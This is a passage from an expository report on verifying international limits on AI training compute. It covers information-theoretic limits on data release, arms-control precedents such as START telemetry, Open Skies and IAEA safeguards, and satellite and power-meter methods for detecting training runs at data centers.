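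The label "training" also goes beyond what the detector measures, which is a persistent rhythm. A large batch of inference jobs can produce one too, and so can the power management of a single A100 chip, whose rhythm Kimpson and colleagues measured at about 0.3 to 0.45 cycles a second. A falsely accused operator may need the original trace as much as a suspicious state does.

A verdict then applies the agreement's definitions. Two inspectorates could treat repeated calculations differently and both announce "compliant".

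### Why later analysis cannot restore the loss

Information theory puts a general limit on what anyone can learn from processed data. Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Let V be the fact in dispute, Y a measurement that V has shaped, and Z a release computed from Y. Then

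I(V;Z) ≤ I(V;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. In the averaging example, V is which of the two workloads ran. Suppose each was equally likely. Ten readings a second show which one ran, so I(V;Y) is one bit. One-second averages don't help tell them apart, so I(V;Z) is zero.

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof, which adds up what Y and Z together reveal about V in two different orders:

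I(V;Y) + I(V;Z|Y) = I(V;Z) + I(V;Y|Z).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Since Z comes from Y alone, it adds nothing for someone who has Y, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(V;Y) is at least as large as I(V;Z). The last term is the exact amount of information about V lost in processing.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that random processing, such as adding noise, cannot increase the information either. Processing loses information when it merges different values, as averaging does, but not when it relabels them one for one, as converting watts to kilowatts does.

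The inequality applies to a release taken by itself. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that information shrinks in this way when there are no additional sources. A state that also had a recording of network traffic might be able to tell the two workloads apart. An inspectorate that had interviewed the staff could issue a verdict containing more information than the power record, but other states would then have to trust its account of the interviews.

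Sometimes processing loses nothing relevant. If I(V;Z) equals I(V;Y), Z is a sufficient statistic for V, meaning that the summary Z keeps all the information the full measurement Y had about V. For example, an analyst can find a chip's energy use over an hour by adding up 3,600 one-second averages, which gives the correct total of 0.7 kilowatt-hours for both workloads. But the same averages are useless for finding the rhythm.

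Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on assumptions about how the data was produced. Keeping only the frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second is enough if all training resembles the training Gargiulo tested, which a skeptical state may doubt. States therefore have to agree on what question the summary must answer and how the monitored system behaves before they can agree that the summary is good enough.

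### How little a proof can reveal

The same mathematics sets a minimum on disclosure. If V is a function of a secret S, then

I(S;Z) ≥ I(V;Z).

Proving a fact about a secret reveals at least the information contained in that fact. Suppose rivals think a training run is equally likely to fall in any of 16 size bands, eight of them below a legal threshold. Learning the exact band would give them four bits of information. Proving that the run stayed below the threshold rules out eight bands, which reveals one bit. A good protocol can keep the other three bits secret, but any protocol that proves the run stayed below the threshold must reveal at least that one bit.

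Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, treat the choice of release as an optimization problem. Among all releases that keep at least R bits of information about the measurement, the privacy funnel selects the one that leaks least about the secret:

minimize I(S;Z), subject to I(Y;Z) ≥ R.

In their model, the recipient is both a legitimate user of the data and a possible adversary, like a rival government. Their algorithm starts with the full record and merges pairs of values, each time choosing the pair whose merger reduces leakage most while keeping enough useful information. The resulting release may be good but not the best possible.

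*Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) gives a condition under which a release can leak nothing about a secret. *Robust Privatization with Multiple Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff* (2020) works out the case where the secret is a function of the data. If a record holds ten bits and the secret accounts for four, the owner can release up to six bits without leaking any of the secret, but a release of eight bits must leak at least two bits of it.

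This has limited use for monitoring. The leak-free bits are by definition unrelated to the secret, so they provide no evidence of compliance if compliance depends only on the secret.

Bit counts are also an imperfect measure of harm. A release that reveals a whole 1,000-bit secret in one case in a hundred leaks only ten bits on average. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) notes that one release can have lower mutual information with a secret than another and still make the secret easier to guess, and that a release that scores well on a measure of usefulness may have no practical use.

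Macdonald and Kemp (2018) show in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* that an inspector learns at least the mutual information on average. An inspector with mistaken beliefs learns more, with no general upper limit, because the data also correct the mistake. A government that had badly misjudged a rival's computing could therefore learn a lot from a small data release.

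If states want to know only whether an operator complied, releasing just the verdict reveals the least, but it leaves them no data to check it with. Releasing the 828 rhythm strengths instead would let them test other explanations, but it would also reveal the length of the operator's training steps. Information barriers, which are devices that measure something secret and release only an agreed result, prevent independent analysis to protect the secret. Other proposals would allow analysis of the data inside a protected site.

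### What published code leaves open

An inspectorate might offer to publish its processing code so that nobody has to take the method on trust. Any state could then read that the code averages over full seconds and conclude that it can't detect a one-second rhythm. The state could also run the code on its own chips to look for errors. But the code would not show whether such a rhythm was present in the monitored data, or which racks somebody had left out before running it.

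Outsiders also wouldn't know whether the inspectorate had run the published version. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) notes that it is very hard to tell which software is running in a particular instance. Writing for the London School of Economics, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll gives the example of a computerized lottery. An expert can confirm that the code calls for a random draw, but the draw may depend on details such as the time of day and the computer's network activity. Nobody can recreate those details afterwards, so even someone with the full code can't confirm that the right person won.

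Public code can also contain errors that everyone misses. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption program that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The program's code was public, yet the flaw went unnoticed for about two and a half years. The article adds that algorithmic transparency "gets you nowhere without the data".

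Publication helps the monitored operator as well. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator who can see the tests may find it easier to pass them while breaking the rules. But a detector can still work when the operator knows how it works. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knew their method and its threshold, and the method still caught 87% of simulated runs within a day against the most effective disguise they tried.

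### Signatures, audits and agreed settings

If a sensor signs its readings, anyone who receives them can run the published code and check the result. Numbering the packets makes gaps visible, as in the seismic network. The sensor has to sign before any averaging, because a signature on one-second averages would only authenticate the column of 700s. A signature also wouldn't show that the sensor was on the right cable, so Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample of them.

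When the readings are too sensitive to release, the operator could publish a hash of each day's file, a short fingerprint that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. Auditors could later open the files from a random selection of days, check that they match their hashes and repeat the processing. The operator would be discouraged from altering results because it wouldn't know which days the auditors would choose. Kroll's lottery problem applies to the random draw, so each side should contribute a sealed number to it before seeing the other's. States that don't take part in the audit would still have to trust the auditors, unless they take turns auditing or send their own auditors.

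Agreeing on the settings in advance addresses a separate suspicion that one side chose them to get the answer it wanted. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same monitoring devices, which should be as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. The parties could also agree on the sampling rate, averaging window and alarm threshold before any data exist. The disadvantage is that these settings reflect only what the parties knew when they signed the agreement. If they choose settings for one-second training steps, keep only the resulting scores, and later learn that large runs take eleven seconds per step, they cannot reanalyze the earlier data with better settings.

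One remedy is to keep the signed readings under seal at the site, much as the test ban treaty's auxiliary stations keep their recordings until the treaty's data center requests them. At 20 readings a second and 16 bits each, a meter produces about 3.5 megabytes a day. A thousand rack meters would produce about 1.3 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. It would be harder to get the operator to agree in advance on who may open the record and on what grounds.

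## Earlier treaties that shared data in limited form

Governments have previously agreed on who may see records that they guard more closely than seismograms. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged recordings of missile tests. More than 30 countries let one another photograph their territory from the air. Engineers have built devices that check a nuclear warhead without displaying what they measure, and states send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts of their nuclear material that other states never see. These arrangements protect secrets at different stages between taking a measurement and drawing a conclusion, so outsiders get very different amounts of data to analyze.

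### Missile tests under START I

During a test flight, a long-range missile measures its own acceleration, temperatures and pressures and radios the readings to the ground. These readings are called telemetry, as are an AI chip's readings of its own power use. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required each side to give the other the telemetry from its missile tests.

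The treaty limited the number of warheads and the throw-weight, roughly the load that missiles can carry toward their targets. Soviet missiles had a total throw-weight of 6,626 metric tons in 1990, and the treaty cut this to 3,600. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that telemetry helped check throw-weight and the number of reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

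A missile's acceleration reveals how much it is carrying. If an engine pushes with a force of 300,000 newtons and the missile has a mass of 10,000 kilograms at that moment, it accelerates at 30 meters per second squared. With another 500 kilograms on board, it would accelerate at only 28.6. The treaty required an acceleration profile with at least five values a second, normally precise to better than 0.1 meters per second squared. In this example, an analyst who knew the thrust could detect about 33 extra kilograms.

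The tester calculated that profile, but the other side also received data it could use to check it. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also required the tester to deliver tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, a summary of any gaps, and a description of how the signal was put together, all within 65 days. The description covered the number of bits in each word, the position of every measurement in the stream and any compression.

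A tape is nearly useless without this information. For example, the sixteen bits 0000000100101100 represent 300 if read as one number, but 1 and 44 if read as two eight-bit numbers. An analyst who knows that 300 is right still has to find out whether it is a temperature or a pressure, and in what units.

The treaty required testers to name the measurements and give conversion factors only for data on acceleration, stage separation and the release of reentry vehicles. The other side received nearly every channel, but was told the meaning of only a few.

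The side receiving the tapes also needed a machine that could play them. Each side had to demonstrate its equipment, give the other a chance to acquire it and, on request, provide training and spare parts. The United States demonstrated new equipment in Washington in August 1992, and Russia did the same in Moscow in January 1993. Neither could normally pass the equipment or its manuals to countries outside the treaty.

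START I banned encrypting or jamming the data that missiles broadcast during test flights, as well as sending it on narrow radio beams that only a few receivers could pick up. On up to 11 test flights a year, however, the tester could encrypt some of the data from the missile's front section, which includes the reentry vehicles, or record it on board instead of broadcasting it. To keep testers from using this exception to hide data about the rocket stages, the treaty forbade them to send that data through a reentry vehicle's transmitter.

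The ban on narrow beams let the other side record the broadcast with its own antennas and compare its recording with the tapes. The tester still chose what to measure, and nobody outside could inspect the sensors. But if the tester altered a tape, the other side might already have a recording that would reveal the change.

### What New START narrowed

START I expired in December 2009. New START, which entered into force in February 2011, kept the telemetry exchange but made it much smaller.

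| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Every test flight | Up to five a year by agreement, in practice one |
| Part of the flight | The whole flight, with exceptions for the front section | From first-stage ignition to the command that separates the payload |
| Encryption | Banned, with limited exceptions | Banned only on launches offered for exchange |
| Measurements the tester had to name | Acceleration, stage separation and release of reentry vehicles | The separation command |
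| Delivery | Within 65 days of the flight | Within 60 days of a yearly decision about the previous year's launches |

The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, still required a full description of the signal's format. *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012), from the treaty's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, also required each side to show its recordings running on a working player. A second agreement, made the same day, limited the shared data to part of the flight and to named measurements.

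The data could be more than a year old when they arrived. The commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, dated 7 February 2012, covered launches from 2011. Delivery could take another 60 days, so a recording from February 2011 could take 14 months to reach the other side.

A bigger weakness was that the tester announced before each launch whether it might share the telemetry, and could encrypt everything on launches it had ruled out sharing. An operator who picks which racks to report has the same advantage.

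The two governments could accept this because they no longer needed telemetry to check any particular limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. START I had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and banned test flights with more. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and up to ten times a year inspectors could go to a base and count those on a missile of their choice. The two governments kept the telemetry exchange mainly to show openness.

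The telemetry exchange also required the two sides to agree every year on the number of launches it would cover. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) reports that Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. Russia also refused to meet in the commission to agree on the number of launches, so the United States withheld its telemetry. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing its main limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). By late September, talks on a replacement had still not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have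 Started 'Yesterday'*).

### Open Skies: a limit on the camera

The Treaty on Open Skies, which entered into force in 2002, allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft carry cameras with a resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, which can distinguish a tank from a truck but can't show much of the equipment on the tank. Because the cameras never capture finer detail, nobody has to blur or cut the images before sharing them.

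The observing and observed countries both receive the data from a flight, and any other member can buy a copy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). A small country with no satellites can therefore study the same pictures as a great power. BITS (2019), a German research center, adds that the images' authenticity is largely undisputed. Crew from the observed country fly on the aircraft, and its experts can examine the cameras before takeoff, so a government would find it hard to call the pictures forgeries.

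Whether a camera stays within the Open Skies Treaty's resolution limit depends on its height as well as its lens. A camera that resolves 30 centimeters from 2,000 meters up will resolve about 15 centimeters from 1,000 meters. When a country wants to certify an aircraft, experts from the other members inspect its sensors, examine pictures it has taken of test targets on the ground, and use the results to set a minimum flying height for each camera. New types of sensor need the approval of every member, so one government can hold up an improvement. In 2018 the United States at first refused to certify a new Russian aircraft but later agreed.

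Members of the Open Skies Treaty accept only a fixed number of observation flights. The treaty's annexes, as hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, set the quota at 12 for Ukraine and two for Portugal. An observing country must give at least 72 hours' notice, which is enough time to hide a missile launcher but not a building. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the host may change the route only for safety reasons. Russia nevertheless refused flights over Chechnya and limited them over Moscow and along part of its border with Georgia, leaving gaps that unprocessed images of the rest of the country could not fill.

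Disputes about secrecy continued despite the resolution limit. When the United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using the images to choose targets for precision weapons, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Each picture was within the agreed limit, but a large collection could still help a military planner. The United States left that November. Russia followed in 2021 and cited the handling of data as one of its reasons, according to GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies*. It had wanted the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of Russia to Washington, which was no longer a member.

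Companies now sell satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimeters, slightly sharper than the Open Skies Treaty allows on its observation flights. Images from those flights are still easier to use in a dispute, because both sides know how the camera worked and have copies of the same images.

### Warheads and the box that both sides must trust

The radiation from a warhead can reveal what it is made of and how it is built. Nuclear powers do not let foreign inspectors record that radiation in full, and spreading much of the information to countries without nuclear weapons would also be dangerous.

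New START avoided the problem by limiting inspectors to simple checks. Inspectors counted reentry vehicles under covers that hid their shape. On the American Trident II missile, they also checked that the gap between the top of the cover and the top of the third-stage motor was within three centimeters of an agreed benchmark. Inspectors could bring radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear, but from 2017 those detectors could measure only neutrons. If the host found that a detector could measure any other type of radiation, the detector had to leave the country. Both sides could put their own seals on its carrying case.

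Under an agreement to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a warhead, which is harder than confirming that it isn't. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to check sensitive plutonium behind an information barrier. The detector takes a full measurement inside a closed box, a computer in the box compares it with agreed criteria, and a light shows green for a pass or red for a fail. Governments have tested prototypes, but no treaty in force uses them on warheads.

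The attribute method checks a few properties of an object, for example that it contains plutonium, that the plutonium exceeds an agreed mass, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below one to ten, as in weapons. The method needs no secret reference data, but a host could pass the test with suitable plutonium that was never part of a weapon.

The template method compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. It is much harder to fool, provided that the reference warhead was real. Inspectors might choose that warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to deploy fakes. The recording is secret, so both sides have to guard it between inspections.

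The host and the inspector must both trust the box that measures the warhead. The host needs to know that it will not store the measurement or leak it by radio, and the inspector needs to know that its green light depends on the measurement and not on a hidden switch. Whoever builds the box could cheat, and once it has measured a warhead, the host won't let the inspector take it away to examine it. One solution is to build many identical boxes, let the inspector pick some at random to take apart beforehand, and use the others. Another is to keep the electronics simple. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a prototype around a processor designed in 1975, long before anyone had a reason to plant a fault in it for this purpose.

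Even with a perfect box, an outside government has nothing to reanalyze and can only accept the result or reject the whole procedure.

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret information. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto a bank of detectors, where each neutron that registers leaves a bubble. Before the inspection, the host secretly puts enough bubbles in each detector that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. A genuine warhead might add 300 bubbles to a detector behind a thick part and 900 to one behind a thin part, so the host starts the first with 700 and the second with 100. After a genuine warhead is tested, both hold about 1,000, with a random scatter of around 32.

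The host could try to pass off a fake warhead by preparing detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the host brings two sealed sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A cheating host would guess the inspector's choice correctly half the time, so the chance of going undetected in all five of five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The Princeton group later tested the principle on cubes of steel and aluminum. Cryptographers use zero-knowledge proofs in a similar way to check computations.

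When the objects match, the counts contain nothing secret beyond the fact that they match, so the inspector could publish them all. Any government could then redo the statistics, but it would still have to trust the inspector's account of which warhead served as the reference, who chose the detectors and whether anyone interfered with them. If the objects do not match, the counts show where they differ, which might expose the design of a genuine warhead presented by mistake.

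### IAEA safeguards: conclusions for everyone else

Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and their governments report the totals to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's books, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor stores between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

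The standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a country can object to particular inspectors. Other governments receive the agency's annual conclusions and, in disputed cases, longer reports to its 35-member Board of Governors. Those reports sometimes include figures, such as a country's stock of enriched uranium, that outside experts can use to make their own estimates. The samples, plant designs and camera recordings generally stay with the agency.

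The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out independent analysis. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, and so might have more than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of a suspected waste site that North Korea had not declared. Board members could examine the photographs themselves, but they had to rely on the agency and its laboratories for the chemical analysis.

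Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported no diversion, while Iraq ran a large weapons program at places they weren't checking. Giving every government the inspectors' full data would not have exposed that program, because the data covered only declared material. The agency later gained wider powers to ask about undeclared activities, and governments can pass it their own intelligence.

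### How much each arrangement lets others analyze

| Arrangement | What others receive | What they have to trust | Scope for a different conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I telemetry | Recordings, format data and a few named measurements, for treaty partners | The tester's choice and placement of sensors | Wide on throw-weight and warhead numbers, narrow on most other things |
| Open Skies | The same images for any member | The certified camera and the agreed flying height | Wide on anything large enough to see and left in the open |
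| Information barrier | A pass or a fail | The box, its criteria and any reference warhead | Almost none |
| IAEA safeguards | Conclusions and some figures | The agency's samples, staff and judgment | Small without separate intelligence |

Open Skies is the most similar to the seismic network, because all members can work from the same unprocessed data. START I gave its parties more technical detail but restricted it to a small group. The two arrangements that protect the most sensitive secrets give outsiders the least information.

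AI computing lacks some of the conditions that made even these compromises possible. A missile test is a single event that sends out radio signals the other side can intercept, whereas training can run for months inside a building, with data moving over cables the operator owns. Both superpowers also had missiles to test, so each had something to gain from an exchange. A country with few AI chips has little to offer in return for another's data.

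Limiting the sensor's resolution is also harder when monitoring AI training. A tank is much bigger than the secret details on it, so an image with 30-centimeter resolution can show the tank without revealing those details. In a power recording, the same rhythm reveals both that training is happening and the sensitive step length, so a meter too coarse to reveal the step length would also miss the training.

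Templates suit warheads because a country builds many copies of a few designs and keeps them for decades. AI developers change their models, software and chips all the time, so a reference recording could be out of date within months. There are also far more items. START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas the world has some 20 million frontier AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s should sit in a monitored facility. The agreement would support independent checks by the United States and China, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

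An IAEA inspector who doubts last year's plutonium accounts can weigh the plutonium again. Chips, however, look the same whether they were used to train a forbidden model or to serve a permitted one. The model might survive as a file, but the operator can copy it elsewhere and delete the original in minutes. Inspectors may therefore have nothing to measure unless someone recorded the computation as it happened.

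## Satellite images and power use of a whole data center

Outsiders can study a data center's building, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images without anyone's permission, and the operator can't easily hide these features. A power meter shows much more of what a site does from hour to hour, but the verifier needs permission to install one or access to a meter that a utility already runs.

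### What outsiders can see

A large data center has cooling units on or around the roof, rows of backup generators and a substation, while a warehouse of the same size mainly has loading bays and trucks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters are sharp enough to show these features. They cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide coarser images for free. A government that doubts an analyst's account of a known site can buy the image and count the cooling units itself.

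Pictures have already contradicted what companies said. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite pictures showed unfinished foundations that month and steel still going up in August, though Khazna may have meant something else. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines that spring, when the company had permission for only 15.

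Pictures also give a rough idea of a site's power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates the size of the load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the institute counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. An estimate based on the cooling water flow given in a permit was almost the same.

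Based on equipment specifications, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has a capacity between about 70 and 140. Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. This mistake once led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much power. Permits and company statements help catch such errors. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

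To convert power into computing capacity, analysts need to know which chips a data center contains, and they often have to guess from what the owner has been buying. That guess greatly affects the estimate. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts and the equivalent of 818,000 H100 chips. It lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, at only 946 megawatts but the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s. Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt because it uses different chips.

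The institute estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is itself an estimate. Much of the remaining capacity may be at sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported was based on a count of chips and on earlier data.

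Ordinary satellite images show little of what happens once a building is finished. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored smears on the rooftop cooling fans as evidence that two of the site's buildings are running. A satellite camera can record different colors a moment apart, so turning blades appear smeared with color. It is harder still to tell from images who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of that site, but no image could show how much of it each one uses.

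Thermal cameras detect heat directly. The British company SatVu has published a thermal image of what it calls a major US data center, which shows the cooling systems and substations operating. The site is the country's largest cryptocurrency mine and consumes 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image has a resolution of 3.5 meters, the same as that of a new SatVu satellite launched in March 2026. At that resolution, an analyst can probably tell whether a building is operating, but not whether it is mining cryptocurrency or training AI, since either would make the roof hot.

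### Where size stops giving a site away

A thousand H100-class chips need about 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten use this rule to work out how small a site can be before it blends in with ordinary buildings. The times in the table assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the rate used earlier for the 100,000-chip cluster.

| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
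|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel or supermarket | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 79 years | 9.5 months |

A 10-megawatt data center stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt site looks normal. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all the smaller sites, but the sample included only four of them.

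Electricity bills stop being distinctive at about the same point. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. There may be as many as 30,000 above 1 megawatt. A 0.1-megawatt data center is one of millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

The value of satellite pictures depends on the threshold in the agreement. If the limit is 10^26 operations, a hidden 1-megawatt site would take eight years to reach it, so the site hardly matters. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid training above 10^24 operations, and the same site could reach that limit in a month.

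The 10-megawatt threshold is also uncertain. It rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a determined operator having a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Instruments the grid already has

Electric utilities monitor some large customers much more closely than a satellite can. A phasor measurement unit records voltage and current on the grid with exact timestamps and reports 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Other recorders sample the waveform itself thousands of times a second, as Chatterjee (2026) explains in a presentation on monitoring large loads.

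The utility Dominion Energy has used such instruments on an AI training site for more than a year. They recorded a cycle that repeated about every two and a half seconds (0.40 hertz), which observers at first mistook for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) shows that the pattern changed over two months, although most models of these loads assume it stays the same. These measurements from a working site show that a rhythm in the chips' training activity can still be detected at the grid.

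Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation, at nearly 15 hertz, that came from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The facility's owner confirmed that its backup-power units had caused it. Even a utility with excellent data may need to ask the customer what caused a signal, whereas seismologists can usually interpret a waveform without help from the country where it started.

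More utilities will soon have records like these. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, first recommended that large loads have high-speed monitors, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the alert requires grid companies to take seven actions, because large computing loads can drop or oscillate within seconds and leave no time to react. The actions cover recording instruments, among other things, and the update lists AI training as one of the loads that companies were not handling adequately.

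However, the data go to companies on the domestic grid. A foreign government that relied on the data would have to trust a utility that operates under the laws of the state being monitored.

Swings in a data center's power use can also spread through the grid beyond the utility's meter. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* simulated data centers whose power use pulsed about once a second, which made groups of generators in different parts of the grid swing against each other. In principle, a sensor plugged into a distant wall socket might pick up this rhythm. It would be AI computing's closest equivalent to a seismic wave, because the signal would travel along a path the operator doesn't control. But the study didn't test this, and if many sites contributed to the same swing, it would be hard to trace it to one of them.

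### A meter on the site's supply

The verifier could instead install its own meter on the cable that feeds the site. The meter would record power rising and falling as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients, often about once a second.

The rhythm is almost invisible on a single chip, because a lone chip doesn't have to wait to exchange data with others. Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only a few watts on an A100 drawing 370 watts. Each chip's swing is much deeper in a cluster, and the swings add up when the chips run in step. The combined swing of 10,000 chips is then 10,000 times that of one chip in the cluster, while unrelated fluctuations of equal size grow only 100 times, the square root of 10,000.

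The researchers had no power recordings from a large training site, so they simulated one. Its main job takes 90% of the peak power available for AI work. The remaining 10% goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further. In half of the simulated recordings, the main job is training, and its power use drops by about 30% during each exchange, at a frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. In the other half, the main job is inference, and its power use fluctuates irregularly.

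The model also includes drift in the rhythm, because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others. A test for a rhythm at a fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs without drift, but only 23% with moderate drift. The researchers' own detector follows the rhythm as it changes, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It caught every run with moderate drift and 96% with the most drift they tried, using five minutes of data and with false alarms in 1% of windows. No detector could have done more than four percentage points better on these simulations.

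The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which is enough to follow rhythms up to 1 hertz. Faster rhythms show up at a false, slower frequency (1.5 hertz looks like 0.5), but the detector still finds them. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. A meter that filters out fast changes before it samples would need about 3.4 readings a second. Each reading also has to average over no more than half a second, for the reason shown in the earlier averaging example.

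A very fast meter would add little at this point on the cable, because much of the detail that a probe on one chip picks up is lost before it gets there. A chip's power can change within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* notes that the power supplies between the chip and the grid keep the whole site's power from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds.

Slow training is a bigger gap, because the detector does not search for steps as long as the eleven seconds estimated for DeepSeek. Dominion's 0.40-hertz cycle is within the detector's range, but it is slower than any of the main training runs in the simulations. The verifier could search lower frequencies, though the software would then have to analyze longer stretches of data at a time.

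### From five minutes to a day

With about three false alarms a day at an honest site, the verifier needs a rule for combining many five-minute windows. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They convert it to

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the values together as the day goes on. If the product passes 1,000, the verifier declares that the site is training.

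An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Five such suspicious windows in a row multiply it by 3,125, which would raise the alarm after 25 minutes. At an honest site, ordinary windows soon cancel out a single odd one. The verifier can stop at any time, and the chance of a false accusation stays at about one in a thousand, provided the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the rule raised three false alarms.

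By this calculation, an operator that did not try to hide would usually set off the alarm within half an hour. Against the most effective disguise the researchers tried, the rule detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. That disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result, but they measured this increase only on a very small model.

All these rates come from simulated power traces. The training part of the model follows published measurements, but the inference part is based on the researchers' own assumptions. If real inference is more regular than assumed, honest sites would trigger more false alarms. Alarms at a real site might also come in clusters, which would violate the assumption that they are independent.

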